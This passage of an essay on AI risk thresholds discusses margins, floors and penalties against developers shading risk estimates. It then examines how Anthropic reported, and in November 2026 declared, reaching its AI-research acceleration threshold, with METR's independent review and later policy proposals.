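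Theory doesn't clearly favour secrecy either. Zhao (2023) models a regulator that assesses banks from their own reports and must decide whether to reveal its assessment rule. The best policy is to reveal the rule when it is more likely to encourage manipulation, and to keep it secret otherwise.

Setting the factor after the developer submits its estimate helps if the factor depends on what the regulator finds. For example, the factor could be 5 if an outside team can reproduce the main inputs, 10 if it can't, and 30 if the developer left out unfavourable evidence. The developer can know this schedule in advance, because understating the risk makes the higher factors more likely. The Basel multiplier worked in a similar way, although it relied on trading losses, which have no equivalent here.

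A practical reason to put the margin on the estimate is that a regulator who tightened the limit instead would need a separate limit for each developer.

### Floors that no estimate can go below

A minimum estimate sounds like an obvious fix, but a single floor for all models doesn't work. If the floor is f, the rule becomes

k × max(r, f) ≤ T.

If f is above T/k, no model can pass; otherwise, any developer can pass by reporting a low enough number. The floor in banking works because it depends on each bank's assets, and because a bank with a higher figure has to hold more capital rather than being rejected.

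An AI floor would also have to depend on something an outsider can check. The regulator could publish a standard estimate for each level of tested capability, with reductions for safeguards that outsiders have verified. Suppose the standard estimate for models like the one in the running example is 4 in 100,000. If the floor is 72.5% of that estimate, the developer can't report less than 2.9 in 100,000. Multiplying this by ten gives 29 in 100,000, which is still almost three times the limit, so shading the estimate wouldn't get the model approved.

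At that point the test result effectively determines the decision, and the floor has become a capability trigger expressed as a probability. A developer can still earn approval through better safeguards. But if the standard estimate is wrong, the error affects every developer at once.

Floors on individual inputs are less drastic. A regulator could require every developer to assume at least a certain number of attackers, or at least a 1% chance that a filter fails. This would limit how far developers could shade those inputs, but they could still shade the rest.

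### Penalties for understatement

Plosser and Santos cite a result from the economics of law enforcement that the expected punishment has to be larger than the cost of reporting honestly. If approval is worth B to the developer, the chance of detection is q and the fine is F, then shading doesn't pay when

qF > B.

Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to a developer, and only a catastrophe would reveal that it had shaded its risk estimate. If the risk is 3 in 100,000 a year, the fine for a catastrophe in the first year would have to exceed $33 trillion to deter shading. No company could pay that, and the worst catastrophes might leave nobody to collect it. If audits would detect shading one time in five, a fine of just over $5 billion would be enough.

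Penalties therefore have to depend on things that regulators can discover more often. An inaccurate estimate doesn't prove that the developer deliberately lowered it, because if errors are typically tenfold, 16% of honest estimates will be at least ten times too low. It is fairer to punish a developer for withholding a test result, or for giving the regulator a lower figure than it gave its board or its insurers. The German banks' interest rates revealed risks that their official estimates didn't, and an AI developer's private figures might do the same.

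Penalties also need to come quickly. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital benefits immediately from understating its risk and faces higher requirements only later, when it may find capital easier to raise. A developer racing a competitor is in a similar position, and might accept a large fine in two years to release its model today. The power to withdraw the model as soon as a retest contradicts the developer's results would probably deter it more than a later fine.

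## What happened when a developer came close to its own threshold?

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not by enough to reach a threshold in its safety policy. In November it announced that it had reached the threshold. By then METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's records and had concluded that Anthropic might have reached it by mid-July.

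This was close to a worst case for a rule without a margin, because the best estimates fell almost exactly on the threshold and the company that had to act on them was also the first to judge them.

### What counts as a doubling

Faster research could lead to catastrophe indirectly, because models may improve faster than people can study them and staff may stop understanding how their own company builds AI.

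Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has two routes to the threshold. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, the first is a single model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is about the pace of progress across models, and it has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, meaning as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline rate.
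- It is plausible that AI doing research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.

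Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment. In the earlier example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

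Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates the requirement at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now that researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

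The policy's treatment of acceleration changed during 2026. In February, the same month as version 3.0, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any domain. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. METR maintained this objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account corrections Anthropic planned to make. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for automating AI research among its policy changes. The second route in version 3.4 covers the possibility METR had raised, whether or not METR's review prompted it.

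METR calls the result an "early warning threshold", which implies that a doubling would come some way before serious danger. The threshold is therefore itself a kind of buffer, but nobody knows how large it is, and the policy has no further margin for errors in measuring the doubling.

### From "not yet" to "met"

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that it had become less confident that it was below the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one.

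Anthropic gave METR a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The company still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa and Zinner both report that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

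On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

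Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it changed its account in successive versions of the prospectus. Zinner traces the changes:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
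- On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than by what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before that last filing, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But the difference is easy to miss, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

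The word "expect" in the policy made the November decision possible. Without it, Anthropic would have had to wait for finished models to show a doubling, and by then the faster research would already have happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

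### How close to the line?

The publishable part of METR's case relies mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The index is Anthropic's version of one developed by Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The last two columns apply Anthropic's actual threshold and a hypothetical lower one to METR's figures.

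| Estimate | Pace (old rate = 1) | Trigger at 2 | Trigger at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | Not reached | Reached |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.5 | Not reached | Just reached |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 | Reached | Reached |
| Lowest result from other choices of analysis | 1.1 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Highest result from other choices of analysis | 2.9 | Reached | Reached |
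| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Not reached | Not reached |

If the uncertainty follows roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true pace is above 2 is between 40% and 55%, depending on how one treats the interval's lopsided shape. This estimate accounts only for statistical error. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

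The baseline matters as much as the new data. If the old rate was 5% slower than METR's figure, the main estimate rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and reaches the threshold. The baseline could be off in either direction. AI may already have been helping Anthropic's researchers in 2025, which would make the old rate too fast for a fair comparison. METR also thinks progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

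Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Either the earlier scores underrated Anthropic's models, so part of the later rise isn't real, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A rate of progress also takes time to measure. Suppose a company's pace doubles overnight, and analysts track the average over the previous twelve months. After t months at the new pace, that average is

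(2t + (12 − t))/12 = 1 + t/12.

It reaches 1.5 after six months and 2 only after a year. A six-month average would reach 2 in half the time, but it would be less reliable because it would be based on fewer models.

Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them are available sooner, but they can be badly wrong. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on later evidence that included its own tests of the model.

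### Honest uncertainty, or a favourable summary?

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair description of a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and most of METR's relevant researchers leaned toward the same view after seeing the data. Anthropic also shared the awkward figures with METR, its reviewer, in a private report, which allowed METR to calculate 1.97. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

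The public wording was still misleading in one respect. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" may reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The private report included the possibility that Anthropic had passed the threshold, which was the most important thing for an outsider to know.

Anthropic is best described as having rounded an uncertain number to the side of the threshold that required less of it. Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic deliberately skewed its estimate. A sharp threshold encourages such rounding even when a developer acts in good faith, because the small difference between 1.97 and 2 changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

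Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Reaching the threshold no longer obliged the company to stop anything, so it had less reason to deny being close than under its older policy, which included a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as presenting automated AI research as the core of the business plan, with Anthropic warning that it would lose to rivals without it. Some investors may therefore have welcomed news that the threshold was close. On the other hand, a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued, which may help explain why Anthropic made its frankest statements there.

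### Would a trigger at 1.5 have helped?

A trigger at 1.5 would have taken effect by August at the latest, when Anthropic's private estimate was already just below 2. The company declared that it had met the actual threshold almost three months later. At 81-fold growth a year, effective compute triples in three months.

A rule-out condition would have had nearly the same effect. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2, which would probably have been enough to meet the rule-out trigger in its 2025 policy. The two approaches also lead to a similar number here. If the uncertainty is about as wide as METR's interval, a developer needs a central estimate of about 1.5 to be 95% sure that the pace is below 2.

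But the lower trigger would have depended on the same disputed data. The table includes estimates of 1.1 and 1.4 as well as 1.9, so people could have argued about whether Anthropic had reached 1.5, just as they argued about whether it had reached 2. A developer with an estimate of 1.47 could have reported "less than a factor of 1.5".

The cause of the acceleration would have been just as contentious. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50%. When a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, the company will give them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power causes some of the acceleration. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts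 for only 55% of the growth, even before allowing for other causes.

Suppose a rule counted only the part of the acceleration that AI caused. The main estimate is 0.9 above the old rate of 1, so attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives a pace of 1.72, while attributing half gives 1.45. A trigger at 1.5 would be met in the first case but not the second. Anthropic's actual rule avoids this problem fairly well, because it only requires that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration, which is probably true in both cases.

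A wrong answer would do less harm at the lower trigger. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that it is below 1.5, the argument can continue before it reaches 2, though it is unclear how much time that would allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a system card in late September, and that adding internal models later raised another estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These figures suggest that an estimate can move from one trigger to the other in weeks as new data arrive, but they don't show that the pace itself rose that quickly, because they use different methods and the first is only a minimum.

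Acting on a false alarm would have been a fairly small burden. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and better internal testing of its safeguards. Zinner points out that the policy keeps these plans separate from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. None of the company's own plans listed here requires it to stop training. The calculation used earlier for safeguards implies that measures like these should start well before anyone is sure they are necessary.

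### What METR's access changed

One advantage of a capability trigger is that a second team can normally repeat the test. Anthropic's threshold mostly lacks this advantage because the evidence is the company's whole rate of progress, including unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that someone who sees only the public models could argue that there was one jump, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change in pace, but the internal models make that much harder to believe.

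METR therefore needed information from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

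Earlier reviews had much narrower terms. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had ten business days to test the model remotely, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR looked for evidence of accelerated research but did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

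An outside evaluator can correct for a developer's bias but can't resolve ambiguity in the evidence. With more access, METR could tell the public that a crossing was plausible and that the pace had roughly doubled, neither of which Anthropic had conveyed in its August statement. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

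Outsiders who read the same public findings also disagreed. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's review was also slow compared with the events it covered, appearing sixteen weeks after July 15. At 81-fold growth a year, effective compute grows almost fourfold in that time, so a rule that requires waiting for such a review needs a buffer of about 4× to cover that delay alone.

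The arrangement left Anthropic with a lot of control. It could refuse individual requests, and before METR had reached a conclusion, it cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

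### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because details of how Anthropic improves its algorithms could help competitors improve theirs, and a faster race would increase the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

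But that list includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks that might slow research, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its November decision partly on its expectations for future models, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the decision any better than they could the August estimate. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

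More people could examine the evidence while it stays confidential. A second team of evaluators could repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality terms, or a government agency could read the full version. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. Any of these steps would show whether others reach METR's conclusions from the same data, while revealing little to competitors.

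### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive wants to make some of this access compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines legislation for companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly an employee's access and would check that its safety practices worked as described. The government could block the release, internal use or training of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

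Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that they have begun work. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

His proposals also include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the next generation of frontier models. This margin is measured in time and doesn't depend on an estimate of how much AI has accelerated research, so it would apply whether that estimate was 1.97 or 2.03. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "significantly greater", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

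In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks the plan is much too weak. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years.

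He also doubts that a government can block a model without making contested judgments, given the current state of risk assessment, though he would still rather it had that power than leave the decision to companies. He would prefer instead to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Tadepalli also favours restricting that computing power, since he attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to it. An inspector could check compliance with a cap without deciding how dangerous a model is, but would have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips.

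Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei claims that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he doesn't say what probability he means.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap treats the speed of its research as a separate question from the safeguards on any one model, and the company plans to publish a policy framework on that speed by mid-January 2027.
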